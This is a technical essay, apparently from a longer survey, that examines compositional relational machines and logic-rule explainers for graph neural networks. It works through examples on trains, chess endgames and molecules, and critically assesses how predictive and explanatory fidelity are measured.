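Here is an invented CRM with four nodes. Train t1 has a short closed car, while t2 has a short open car and a long closed one.

| Node | Clause | Made from | Incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has a short car | input | – |
| 2 | has a closed car | input | – |
| 3 | has a short car and a closed car | 1 and 2, with $\rho_2$ | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| 4 | has a car that is both short and closed | 3, with $\rho_1$ | 1.5 |

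For t1, all four clauses are true. Nodes 1 and 2 have the value 1, and the others are

$$h_3(t1) = 1 \times \text{relu}(0.8 + 0.5) = 1.3, \qquad h_4(t1) = 1 \times \text{relu}(1.5 \times 1.3) = 1.95.$$

For t2, the first three nodes have the same values as before. The arithmetic at node 4 again gives 1.95, but no car of t2 is both short and closed, so the gate is shut:

$$h_4(t2) = 0 \times 1.95 = 0.$$

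Without the gate, the network would give both trains the same output for any choice of weights.

The network needs one more step to choose a class. Ecosyste.ms' *Compositional Relational Machines (CRMs)*, a copy of the description that accompanies the code, mentions a final layer of two ordinary neurons without clauses, one for each class. Suppose the score for "east" is $h_4$ and the score for "west" is always 1. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives t1 a probability of $e^{1.95}/(e^{1.95}+e^{1}) = 0.72$ of being eastbound, and t2 a probability of $1/(1+e) = 0.27$, so the network classifies t1 as eastbound and t2 as westbound.

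A train whose cars are all long and closed would have $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$. The arithmetic at node 3 would give 0.5, but the gates at nodes 3 and 4 are both shut because their clauses are false. In general, when a clause is false, every clause built from it is also false, and the corresponding part of the network is switched off for that object.

### One number for each clause

Node 3 can only ever have the value 0 or 1.3, and node 4 only 0 or 1.95. In any CRM, once training has set the weights, every node $i$ has a constant $c_i$ such that

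$$h_i(a) = c_i\, f_i(a) \quad\text{for every object } a.$$

The proof goes layer by layer. For an input node, $c_i = 1$. For a later node whose clause is false, both sides are 0. If the clause is true, the clauses of all the node's predecessors are also true, so the predecessors have their constant values $c_j$. The sum is then $\sum_j w_{ji} c_j$ for every such object, and applying $g_i$ gives the constant $c_i$.

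Let $v_{ok}$ be the weight from clause node $o$ in the last layer to the neuron for class $k$, and let $b_k$ be a constant. The score for class $k$ is

$$S_k(a) = b_k + \sum_o v_{ok}\, c_o\, f_o(a).$$

A trained CRM is thus a weighted vote among the clauses of its last layer, however many layers it has. The layers determine which clauses the vote can include and how the weights change together during training. Once the weights are fixed, a single layer could do the same arithmetic. Srinivasan and colleagues leave simpler linear and weighted versions of the machine for later work, but the formula shows that the existing machine already computes a linear function of its final clauses.

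Weights let a CRM reproduce some patterns that a set of clauses without "not" cannot. The black box in the previous section classifies a train as eastbound if it has a short closed car and no long car. A weighted vote can match this with a weight of 2 on the clause about the short closed car and −3 on the clause about the long car.

### Drawing the clauses at random

Srinivasan and colleagues first give a procedure that builds every possible composition up to some depth, but it soon becomes impractical. $\rho_2$ can form 4,950 pairs from 100 input clauses. Adding the originals gives 5,050 clauses, which can form nearly 13 million pairs in the next layer.

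Their practical procedure therefore samples. The user supplies the M-simple clauses, a sample size $s$, and limits on depth. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Make one input node for each M-simple clause.
2. Add a layer by drawing $s$ compositions at random from those that $\rho_2$ can form from existing nodes. Repeat until the depth limit for $\rho_2$.
3. Add further layers in the same way with $\rho_1$, until the depth limit for that operator.

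Putting all the $\rho_2$ layers first excludes no clauses in principle, because the equalities in a derivation can always come last, but the limits do exclude some. For example, "a car that is short, closed and carries a round load" needs two joins and two equalities, so a network with only three layers of composition cannot contain it unless the background knowledge already combines some of these properties.

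Sampling also excludes clauses. With 4,950 possible pairs and a sample of 1,000, each pair has about a 20% chance of getting a node. A network will therefore contain only a small fraction of the derivations that the completeness result guarantees. Two networks built from different random draws will also contain different clauses, and may explain the same prediction differently.

In the experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues limited clauses to two body literals before composition and limited the depth to 3. Each clause also needed a support of at least 10 (the number of examples for which it holds) and a precision of at least 0.5 (the fraction of those examples that belong to the class in question).

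Filters of this kind save a lot of work, but they test each clause on its own, and the precision filter can remove one that would be useful as part of a larger clause. In Michalski's ten trains, "has a short car" covers both groups equally, so its precision is 0.5. With one more westbound train that has a short car, the clause would fail the test, and the rule about a short closed car would lose one of its two components. The support filter does not have this problem, because a clause that holds for fewer than ten examples cannot be part of one that holds for ten or more.

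Srinivasan and colleagues left out $\rho_1$ for the chess and molecule problems, so these networks are incomplete in the same way as the methods with ready-made features. This may matter little in chess, because a position in the problem has only one piece of each kind, so it is clear which piece a condition refers to. It may matter more for molecules, which can have several rings and groups.

### Training on the black box's labels

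Training changes the weights and leaves the clauses as they are. Dash gives the steps for each small batch of objects: compute the class probabilities, compute the loss and adjust the weights by gradient descent. The loss is the cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln P(y_n \mid a_n),$$

where $y_n$ is the class that the black box gives to object $a_n$. It is small when the CRM assigns a high probability to the black box's class. Srinivasan and colleagues used Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the size of the steps for each weight.

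The gates also control which objects can change which weights. Suppose that the black box calls t1 eastbound. In the four-node network, the gradient of the loss on t1 with respect to the weight between nodes 3 and 4 is

$$-(1 - 0.72) \times f_4(t1) \times h_3(t1) = -0.28 \times 1 \times 1.3 \approx -0.36.$$

A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises this weight from 1.5 to about 1.54, which moves the prediction for t1 toward eastbound. For t2, $f_4$ is 0, so the gradient is zero and t2 doesn't change the weight. In general, an object can adjust only the weights that lead to clauses true of it. If a clause holds for ten compounds out of thousands, only those ten affect its weights.

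Training cannot separate two objects that satisfy the same clauses in the last layer, because every node there has the same value for both. The choice of clauses therefore limits predictive fidelity. If 100 compounds satisfy the same final clauses and the black box classifies 70 of them as active, the network can match it on at most 70, whatever the weights. To raise this limit, the builder has to draw more clauses or extend the background knowledge.

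### Reading off an explanation

To explain a prediction, Srinivasan and colleagues start from a node in the last layer of clauses, which they treat as the output nodes. If there are several, they take the one with the largest value. The ancestral graph of this node consists of the node itself, its predecessors, their predecessors and so on back to the inputs. With the clauses written at its nodes, this is the explanation graph. For t1, it looks like this:

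```
has a car that is both short and closed
   └─ has a short car and a closed car
         ├─ has a short car
         └─ has a closed car
```

The top line is the explanation itself, and the lines below it build up to it in small steps. These lower lines follow from the top line, so they add nothing logically, but they help when the clause is long. A chemist can first recognise a ring and a functional group separately, then see how the clause relates them. If the clause at the output node is false, the explanation is empty.

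According to Ecosyste.ms, the published code instead chooses the output node using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted class's score among the nodes of the previous layer according to their contributions. In the method's basic form, a node's contribution is its value times its weight, or $v_{ok}c_o$ if the clause is true. The two methods can choose different nodes, since a node with a large value may have a small or negative weight for the predicted class.

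### When the explanation is withheld

Srinivasan and colleagues run both the CRM and the black box on each input, and if the two predict different classes, the CRM returns an empty explanation. The user therefore needs access to the black box even after training.

With this precaution, a user never sees a clause offered in support of a class that the black box did not predict. But every explanation the user sees then comes from a case where the two models agree, even if the CRM's fidelity is only 70%. To judge the surrogate, the user also needs to know how often it returned nothing. The result can also be empty when the models agree. In the four-node network, the CRM classifies t2 as westbound because node 4 is off. If the black box also classifies t2 as westbound, there is still no explanation, because no output clause is true of the train. The actual reason is that t2 lacks a short closed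 car, and a CRM has no clause to express an absence.

Srinivasan and colleagues also consider training several CRMs and accepting an explanation from any that agrees with the black box, which leaves fewer inputs unexplained. However, the share of inputs explained this way does not measure how well any of the CRMs reproduces the black box. With two classes, a model that guesses at random agrees with the black box half the time, and at least one of five such models agrees on 97% of inputs. The explanations also no longer come from a single global model, since a different CRM may supply each one.

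Agreement on the class is also a weak test of the explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose testing explanation quality directly. They train a second classifier, called a rejector, to score the quality of each explanation, and the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation if the score is below a threshold. An explanation counts as good if it reflects what the model relies on (faithfulness), if repeated explanations of the same prediction are consistent (stability) and if people find it reasonable (plausibility).

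On five data sets, they measured how often each method's score ranked a good explanation above a poor one, where chance would give 0.5. Their rejector scored between 0.67 and 0.99. The usual method, which withholds the model's least confident predictions, scored only 0.24 on a task of telling sleep from waking, so there the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. The rejector had an advantage because its inputs included measurements of faithfulness and stability, which were also used to define a good explanation. The human judgments on these data sets were simulated. The explanations were lists of feature weights, not clauses, but the sleep result is a reason not to treat a reliable prediction as evidence of a reliable explanation.

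### One clause out of a weighted vote

Even when the CRM and the black box agree, the clause shown is only part of what produced the CRM's prediction. Here are five output nodes of a larger invented network. The train has two short cars, one closed with a round load and the other open with a square load. Positive weights favor "east", and the CRM predicts that the train is eastbound if the contributions add up to more than zero.

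| Output clause | True of the train? | Node value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a car that is both short and closed | yes | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| has a short car and a round load | yes | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| has an open car and a closed car | yes | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| has an open car and a round load | yes | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| has a long car and a closed car | no | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

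The total is 0.9, so the CRM predicts "east". The node with the largest value has the clause about a short closed car, which counted against this prediction. Choosing by contribution instead gives the clause "has a short car and a round load". That clause favoured "east", but at least two of the three clauses with positive weights are needed to outweigh the −1.0, and any two are enough.

The last row matters too, although its clause is false. If the train also had a long car, the clause would be true and the node would take its constant value, say 1.5. The node would then contribute −3.0, the total would fall to −2.1 and the prediction would change to "west". Neither method of choosing a node would show the user that the prediction depends on there being no long car. A default rule with an exception, of the kind FOLD learns, would include this condition.

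Experiments with image classifiers give some idea of how much such shortening can distort a weighted model. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a list of named concepts, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and then computes the class from a weighted sum of these scores. A trained CRM has the same final step, with clauses in place of concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, took models trained on photographs of 200 bird species and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the predictions in three existing models, but only 0.12% in their own model, which already used an average of five concepts per class. With 200 classes, a small change in the scores can alter the prediction more easily than with two. But these shortened models kept five concepts for each class, whereas a CRM's explanation shows a single clause.

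A short selection does much better in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). In one experiment, the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for three random concepts, and the top five recovered the model's full accuracy of 76.5%. This model uses only about ten concepts for each prediction. How much an explanation leaves out therefore depends largely on how many terms have appreciable weight, which is easy to measure. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) defines the number of contributing concepts as the average number needed to account for at least a fraction $\tau$ of a class prediction. With $\tau = 0.8$, a similar count for the positive contributions in the table would be three, and the clause with the largest contribution accounts for 42%.

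The builder of a CRM could report this number along with the fidelity, or penalise the weights to favour networks in which few clauses vote. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* notes that reducing the count generally lowers accuracy.

A large number of clauses also makes it harder to conclude that any one of them matters to the black box. Srivastava and colleagues prove that if a network represents each image by $d$ numbers, a linear classifier that receives $d$ or more random mixtures of these numbers can almost surely reproduce any linear classifier on the originals, even though the mixtures are meaningless as concepts. The theorem does not apply directly to clauses, which give only yes or no, but something similar can happen on the training objects. If there are enough clauses and the objects differ enough in which ones they satisfy, some choice of weights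 will fit any labels. Testing on fresh inputs would expose such a fit, but even a good test result would only support the vote as a whole, and would not show that the clause the user sees matters.

Other designs include the weights in the explanation. In *Neural Reasoning Networks* (2024), each node is a weighted "and" or a weighted "or". The explanation algorithm works backwards from the output. At each node, it uses the weights and the values of the other inputs to calculate what value each input must have for the node to reach its required level. For the train in the table, a similar explanation would list the three clauses that favour "east", along with the facts that two of them are needed and that the train has no long car. It would take longer to read than one clause, but it would describe the vote correctly.

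### A global model read one case at a time

A CRM is a global surrogate in the sense that one set of clauses and weights covers every object. Dash describes the network as a template that one fills in for each object by checking which clauses are true of that object. Two trains that satisfy the same output clauses always get the same prediction and the same explanation, whereas LIME-Aleph's rules for two similar images may be unrelated.

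The explanations also have a simple global form, an ordered list of clauses. Each output node has either the value 0 or its constant $c_o$, so the nodes can be sorted by these constants in one order for all objects. The node with the largest value is then the first in the list whose clause is true of the object. Because the list is the same for both classes, every train in the example with a short closed car gets the explanation "has a car that is both short and closed" if no other node has a larger constant, whether the CRM predicts "east" or "west". Choosing by contribution avoids this because it amounts to using a separate list for each class, sorted by $v_{ok}c_o$.

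A user could print the complete surrogate by listing these clauses with their weights, but with a thousand output nodes it would be far too long to read. The whole CRM may be close enough to the black box to meet the first section's definition of an explanation, but it is not simple enough. The clause shown for one train is simple, but the CRM's fidelity does not measure how well that clause would work as a rule for other trains.

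Someone who reads "eastbound, because it has a short car and a round load" is likely to take the clause as a rule that holds on its own. To check this, the builder can collect new trains that satisfy the clause and count how many the black box classifies as eastbound. Passing the precision filter is weak evidence, since the filter admits clauses that are right only half the time. If the black box classifies 95% of the new trains as eastbound, the clause is a useful rule by itself. If it is 55%, the prediction depended mostly on the other clauses in the vote, and the user should see them too.

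## Tests of compositional relational machines on trains, chess and molecules

Testing a CRM's explanations, and not just its predicted classes, requires problems whose correct explanations are already known. Srinivasan and colleagues used two such problems, one about trains and one about chess positions, along with ten sets of real molecules.

| Problem | Data | Source of the classes | Predictive fidelity | Explanatory fidelity |
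|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 1,000 generated trains | known rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chess | 20,000 positions | known rules | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Molecules | ten sets of about 3,000 | graph neural network | 0.81 on average | unknown |

In the first two problems, the CRM had to imitate a set of written rules instead of a real black box. Dash describes them as synthetic problems with a known target theory. A train belongs to the positive class if it has a short closed car. The chess positions come from an endgame in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. A position is positive if it is illegal when it is White's turn. For example, the rook can't be attacking the black king, because Black would have just left the king in check, which is against the rules. The two kings also can't stand on neighbouring squares.

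Six values describe each position: the file and rank of the white king (A and B), of the rook (C and D) and of the black king (E and F). The correct clause for neighbouring kings is:

`p((A,B,C,D,E,F)) ← adj(A,E), adj(B,F)`

Since `adj` also holds for equal arguments, the clause covers the squares around the black king and the black king's own square.

### Explanatory fidelity

Explanatory fidelity is the share of inputs for which the explanation contains a clause known to be acceptable. Let $E(a)$ be the set of clauses in the explanation graph for an object $a$, and let $A(a)$ be the set of acceptable clauses for it. For $N$ test objects,

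$$\text{explanatory fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[E(a_i) \cap A(a_i) \neq \varnothing\big],$$

where two equivalent clauses count as the same clause.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with the white king on d7, the rook on e1 and the black king on e6. The explanation graph contains the clause "the white rook and the black king are on the same file", so the explanation counts as a success. The kings are also diagonal neighbours, so the clause about kings would have been just as good.

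An explanation passes if the acceptable clause, or one equivalent to it, appears anywhere in its graph. Suppose the acceptable clause for a train is "has a short closed car" and the explanation is "has a short closed car and a round load". The explanation passes because the simpler clause appears below it in the graph, even though the load has nothing to do with the class. If the graph contains only a correct but narrower reason, the explanation fails because that reason isn't equivalent to the acceptable clause.

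The perfect score on trains may also have been easier to achieve than it appears. Under the limit of two conditions per input clause, the network has to compose "has a car that is both short and closed" from simpler clauses. Ecosyste.ms' *crm*, a copy of the notes that accompany the code, lists this clause among the features of the network's first layer. If the clause was an input in the experiment, the result shows only that the network can select the right clause, not that it can compose one.

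### Scoring the negative class

A CRM has no clause for an absence, so the set of acceptable clauses for a negative object is empty. Under the literal definition, every negative object therefore counts as a failure, and a score of 1.0 is impossible on any test set that contains one. Srinivasan and colleagues instead count a negative object as correctly explained if its explanation contains no acceptable clause for the positive class.

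A CRM can hardly fail this test. Every clause in a non-empty explanation graph is true of the object, and any object that satisfies an acceptable positive clause belongs to the positive class. The explanation for a negative object therefore can't contain such a clause, however irrelevant its clauses are, so all the explanation errors in the chess problem must come from illegal positions.

There were 1,044 errors in 10,000 test positions, which gives the reported 0.9. How serious this is depends on how many of the positions were illegal. If each piece stands on a random square, about a third of positions are illegal. On that assumption, the CRM gave an acceptable explanation for only about 69% of the illegal positions. Taken literally, the definition would give a score of about 0.23, since the legal positions would all count as failures. The 69% figure is the most useful of the three because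 it covers only the positions where there was a reason to find.

### The faulty chess explanations

The CRM classified all 1,044 of these positions correctly. The kings were neighbours in 1,033 of them, so almost all the errors in its explanations involve one rule. If the kings are placed at random, their files are equal or adjacent in 22 of 64 cases, and so are their ranks. Both hold in $(22/64)^2 = 11.8\%$ of positions, or about 1,180 out of 10,000. If the test positions were random in this way, the CRM failed to give the right reason for most of those with neighbouring kings.

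The rule about the rook caused almost no trouble, although it applies to about twice as many positions. One difference is that "the rook and the black king are on the same file" is a single condition, which can be an input to the network. The rule about kings needs two conditions, so the random procedure that builds the network has to draw that pair.

The precision filter, with its threshold of 0.5, may have contributed too. Take the clause "the kings' files are equal or adjacent", which is half of the correct explanation. When it holds on a random board, the position is legal only if the ranks are further apart (42 cases in 64) and the rook is on neither the black king's file nor its rank (49 in 64). Ignoring a few rare cases, the precision of the clause is

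$$1 - \frac{42}{64}\times\frac{49}{64} \approx 0.498.$$

This is so close to the threshold that chance variation in the training positions could decide whether the clause gets into the network. The same is true of the matching clause about ranks.

Srinivasan and colleagues found 19 different faulty clauses. Many had an equality where the correct clause has `adj`, such as A = E in place of `adj(A,E)`. Such a clause might be "the kings are on the same file and on equal or adjacent ranks". Every position that satisfies it is illegal, so most chess players would accept it as a reason. It fails because `adj` includes equality, so the correct clause covers more positions. If `adj` excluded equality, the rule about kings would need several clauses, and this one would be close to one of them. Still, a reader who took it as the whole rule would conclude that kings may stand next to each other diagonally.

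The definition of `adj` can't account for all the errors. On a random board, the kings share a square, or are neighbours on the same file or rank, in only about 700 of 10,000 positions. At least 330 of the 1,033 faulty explanations must then concern kings that touch diagonally. These kings differ in both file and rank, so A = E would be false and could not appear in the explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise report that some explanations are too specific even after allowing for the meaning of `adj`, and that others are incorrect. Some of the incorrect ones describe an accidental property of the position. An invented example is "the white king and the rook are on adjacent files", which may be true of an illegal position without making it illegal.

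A CRM's predictions can therefore be perfect while its explanations are wrong, even though every node has a readable definition. Its weighted vote can combine several narrow clauses to identify every pair of neighbouring kings, although none of those clauses is the actual rule. Testing predictive fidelity on more positions would not have revealed the problem, because there were no disagreements to find. Srinivasan and colleagues found it by comparing the readable clauses with rules they already knew.

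### Fidelity on molecules

The ten molecular data sets come from the cancer-cell measurements described in the first section, and each covers one cell line. The black box is the graph neural network from earlier work by Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar. On average, a CRM assigned 81% of compounds to the same class as the network did.

As with the recipe surrogates, a constant answer is the fair baseline. Always giving the network's more common class matches the network 66% of the time on average. For a surrogate with fidelity $F$ and a constant answer with fidelity $m$, the share of the remaining gap that the surrogate closes is

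$$\frac{F - m}{1 - m} = \frac{0.81 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} \approx 0.44.$$

A constant answer disagrees with the network on 34 of every 100 compounds and the CRM disagrees on 19, so the CRM removes about 44% of the disagreements. This is a real improvement over a constant answer, but much less than a reader might infer from the 81% agreement.

On two of the data sets, the constant answer agrees with the network more often than the CRM does (1.00 against 0.90, and 0.91 against 0.89). A score of 1.00 means that the network puts practically every test compound in the same class. That data set must be DLD_1, the only one on which the network is no more accurate than always guessing the more common true class (both score 0.69). The best surrogate here is a one-line rule that assigns every compound to the network's usual class. The CRM's prediction differs from the network's on a tenth of the compounds.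 For the rest, the CRM's rules may give a ring or a functional group as the reason for a class that the network would have assigned to almost any compound.

Without these two data sets, average fidelity is about 0.79 and the constant answer scores about 0.59, so the CRM achieves roughly half the possible improvement over the constant answer. Measures that weight both classes equally, like the one in the next section, partly avoid this problem because a constant answer scores only 50% on them when both classes occur.

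The quality of the explanations for molecules is unknown, because Srinivasan and colleagues had no independent source of acceptable clauses for these data. They show one explanation as an illustration and give no score. They therefore measured explanatory fidelity only on problems where the CRM's predictions were perfect, and the chess result gives little reason to expect better explanations where its predictions are imperfect.

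One can compare explanations without knowing the correct rules. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) runs an explanation method on each of two graph neural networks, an original and its surrogate, and checks whether both methods select the same edges as most important. The paper reports substantial agreement and concludes that the surrogate "preserves the reasoning logic of the original model". That conclusion is too strong, because both methods could select the same edges and be wrong about what the networks use. A similar check on molecules would still give good reason to doubt a CRM's clause if the atoms in the clause were rarely among those that seem to matter to the network.

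### When any of three machines will do

Srinivasan and colleagues also report scores for cases where any one of several CRMs may supply the explanation. The table compares these scores with two calculations. The first replaces every CRM with a coin flip. The second assumes that each CRM agrees with the network on 75% of compounds and that the CRMs' errors are independent.

| Number of CRMs | Reported score | Coin flips | Independent CRMs |
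|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.98 |

With two classes, the score counts a failure only when all the CRMs give the same answer and the network gives the other one, so any disagreement among the CRMs counts as a success. Three coin flips would score higher than the three CRMs did, and a model that always answers "active" paired with one that always answers "inactive" would score 100%.

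All three CRMs' predictions differ from the network's on the same 15% of compounds, whereas with independent errors this would happen on less than 2%. Drawing new random clauses from the same vocabulary evidently does little for these compounds. The network may be responding to something that the background knowledge can't describe, or that takes longer clauses than the depth limit allows. A richer vocabulary or deeper compositions would therefore help more than a fourth CRM.

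### Accuracy on the true labels

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested CRMs as standalone predictors, using the majority vote of three machines. They compared the CRMs with the graph neural network and two other kinds of network that use relational features. One is a deep relational machine (DRM) with 500 randomly selected features, and the other is CILP++, which constructs its features exhaustively. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common true class.

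| Cell line | CRMs | Graph network | DRM | CILP++ | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 786_0 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| A498 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| A549_ATCC | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| ACHN | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BT_549 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| CAKI_1 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CCRF_CEM | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
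| COLO_205 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| DLD_1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DMS_114 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The CRMs are less accurate than the graph network on nine data sets and equal to it on DLD_1. The average difference is between four and five percentage points, and each figure has an estimated standard deviation of one or two points. On DMS_114, no method is more accurate than the constant guess, and the CRMs are eight points less accurate than it.

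The graph network isn't very accurate either, averaging 70%. Its predictions are also more one-sided than the measurements. The class it predicts more often makes up 66% of its predictions on average, while the more common true class makes up 58% of the compounds. A clause that explains its predictions faithfully is therefore weak evidence about which molecular structures slow the growth of cancer cells.

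Srinivasan and colleagues regard these comparisons as preliminary. The CRMs started from about 330 M-simple features, whereas CILP++ constructed between 30,000 and 50,000. The CRMs' results also depend on which clauses the random procedure draws, how many it draws for each layer, the depth limits, the filters and the starting weights. The researchers call for many more experiments to test whether other choices would improve accuracy. These choices also affect fidelity and the clauses users see, so scores from a few networks do not show how much explanations would vary between networks.

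### Later work

The study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in October 2023, and the researchers presented it at a conference on learning and reasoning that year. Dash listed the same synthetic problems and cancer-cell data in a December 2024 talk. According to notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, the code might not be maintained.

Other researchers have since combined logic with graph neural networks. *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic* approximates a trained network's decision function with a layer of logical rules, which explains both single predictions and the model as a whole. That layer uses the network's internal vectors, whereas a CRM uses only its predictions. LIRIS's *The DM2L team publishes at NeurIPS 2025* describes LogiX-GIN, a graph neural network by Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet that people can read directly as logic rules. Neither work extends CRMs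 or tests whether the CRM results on chess or molecules hold up with new random networks.

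## Logical rules for graph neural networks: measured and proved agreement

A CRM can use only the relations that people have put into its background knowledge, so its clauses cannot describe anything else that the network responds to. Other methods avoid this limit by collecting patterns in the graphs, or in the numbers that the network computes. They give each pattern a symbol, such as $p_3$, and fit rules to these symbols. The meaning of each symbol is unknown at first, so the last step, called grounding, ties it to something observable in the input.

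### One example for each concept

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, which starts from local explanations. A separate program marks the edges of each graph that seem to matter most to the network's prediction, and these edges form one or more small subgraphs. A second graph neural network turns each subgraph into ten numbers, and GLGExplainer groups subgraphs with similar numbers into concepts. Another small network then learns to predict the black box's class from the concepts in a graph, in a form that can be converted into a logical formula. The user sees one example of each concept, the subgraph closest to the centre of its group.

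One of the test sets was Mutagenicity, 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The formula for one class was $P_0$, and for the other it was $P_1 \vee (P_0 \wedge P_1)$, where $\vee$ means "or". Azzolin and colleagues leave out negated conditions when they print a formula, so the first formula means "$P_0$ and not $P_1$". As printed, both formulas hold for a molecule that has both concepts.

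Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues object in *GRAPHTRAIL* that local explainers ignore the model's overall behaviour, and that the subgraphs in a group often differ too much for one example to represent them. Their 2024 program, GraphTrail, uses computation trees as concepts. A node's computation tree contains its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, for as many steps as the network has rounds of message passing. This tree includes all the information that reaches the node. Each node has one tree, so a molecule with 30 atoms has only 30 trees to consider, compared with more than a billion subsets of atoms.

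GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values and keeps the top few. It then searches for a formula that minimises the number of disagreements with the network plus a penalty for length, much as ILASP does. Finally, it converts each tree in the formula into a subgraph to show the user.

### LogicXGNN step by step

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a method called LogicXGNN. The revised version, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, puts more weight on grounding. The method has five steps:

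1. **Hash the neighbourhoods.** For each node, take the part of the graph that message passing can reach and compute a short code from its shape. Nodes whose neighbourhoods have the same shape get the same code.
2. **Choose thresholds.** The network represents each graph by the average of its nodes' final lists of numbers. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from these averages, and keep the few positions in the list that it uses, with their thresholds.
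3. **Threshold the activations.** Apply the same thresholds to each single node. A node gets a 1 for each number at or above its threshold and a 0 for each number below.
4. **Build the rules.** Each combination of a code and a string of bits is a predicate, which is true of a graph if at least one node has that combination. Fit a second decision tree that predicts the class from the predicates. Each path through this tree is a rule.
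5. **Ground the predicates.** Find conditions on the input, such as atom types, that pick out the nodes with each predicate.

The idea of thresholding activations and grounding the result comes from earlier work on ordinary networks, which *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The third step is a rough approximation, because a threshold that separates averages may not separate nodes. If a graph's average is above the threshold, at least one of its nodes is too, but a graph with a low average can also contain such a node. The fourth step has a more serious weakness for a surrogate, because the second tree learns only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. Its training data therefore include none of the network's mistakes, which a surrogate should reproduce.

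### Five small graphs

Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five graphs in two classes. Each node has a degree (its number of neighbours) and a type, A or B. The network has one round of message passing and computes two numbers for each node. The first decision tree uses only one of these numbers, with a threshold of 0.18, so each node gets a single bit. The nodes of the five graphs have six combinations of code and bit, $p_1$ to $p_6$.

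The first graph has a central node of type B with three neighbours, two of type A and one of type B. The three outer nodes have neighbourhoods of the same shape, so they share the code `cde85e`. The type-A nodes have the bit 0, which makes them $p_1$, and the outer type-B node has the bit 1, which makes it $p_2$. The central node is $p_4$. The graph therefore has $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ and lacks the other three predicates.

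Doing the same for all five graphs gives two combinations for each class. All five graphs have $p_1$. A graph of class 0 also has either $p_5$ alone or both $p_2$ and $p_4$. A graph of class 1 also has $p_3$, and either $p_2$ or both $p_4$ and $p_6$.

The predicate $p_3$ occurs in every graph of class 1 and in none of class 0, so the second tree classifies a graph by testing only whether it contains $p_3$.

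The last step is to find what $p_3$ means. When predicates share a code, as $p_1$ and $p_2$ do, a small decision tree finds the input feature that separates them, here the node's type. No other predicate shares $p_3$'s code, so the method looks for the feature that varies least among the four nodes that have $p_3$. That feature is degree, which is 2 for all four nodes. The final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node with exactly two neighbours.

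This sentence is broader than $p_3$. A node with two neighbours has degree 2 whether or not they are joined to each other, but its neighbourhood has a different shape and a different code in each case. The readable rule and the predicate can therefore disagree on a new graph.

Five graphs are also easy to separate. A random yes/no feature splits them into the right two groups with probability 2/32, so at least one of six independent random features does so about a third of the time. Real data sets have more graphs, but they also have more predicates. On BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs, the printed rules include a predicate numbered 4,495, although there are only 800 training graphs. Agreement on the training graphs would mean very little, so the figures below come from separate test graphs.

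### When the picture does not match the rule

GraphTrail's fidelity score is calculated from the computation trees, before the program turns them into pictures of subgraphs. Geng and colleagues found that this conversion gives atoms the wrong labels, because the program matches the atoms in two versions of a tree by their position in a list, although the order can differ. A comment in GraphTrail's code marks the assumption that the order is the same as incorrect. Some of the resulting subgraphs have a hydrogen atom in a ring, which is impossible because hydrogen normally forms only one bond. GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that they had redrawn subgraphs by hand for their paper. They also pointed out that the error doesn't change the fidelity score.

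The clearest case is BBBP, a set of 2,050 molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. GraphTrail's rules agree with the network on 97.2% of molecules when the rules' conditions are trees, but none of the subgraphs it shows the user is chemically valid. Anyone who applied the rules as shown would never find a match, so they would put every molecule in the same class.

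Geng and colleagues use Mutagenicity as the example in their introduction, where they give GraphTrail 66% fidelity and no valid subgraphs. But their tables show that 61.9% of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity are valid, and that its fidelity is 73.9% with trees and 65.9% with the subgraphs that users see.

To catch such failures, Geng and colleagues measure data-grounded fidelity, which checks the final explanation against the input. Let $f(G)$ be the network's class for graph $G$, and let $\hat{y}(G)$ be the class whose rule is true of $G$. With a weight $w_c$ for each class $c$,

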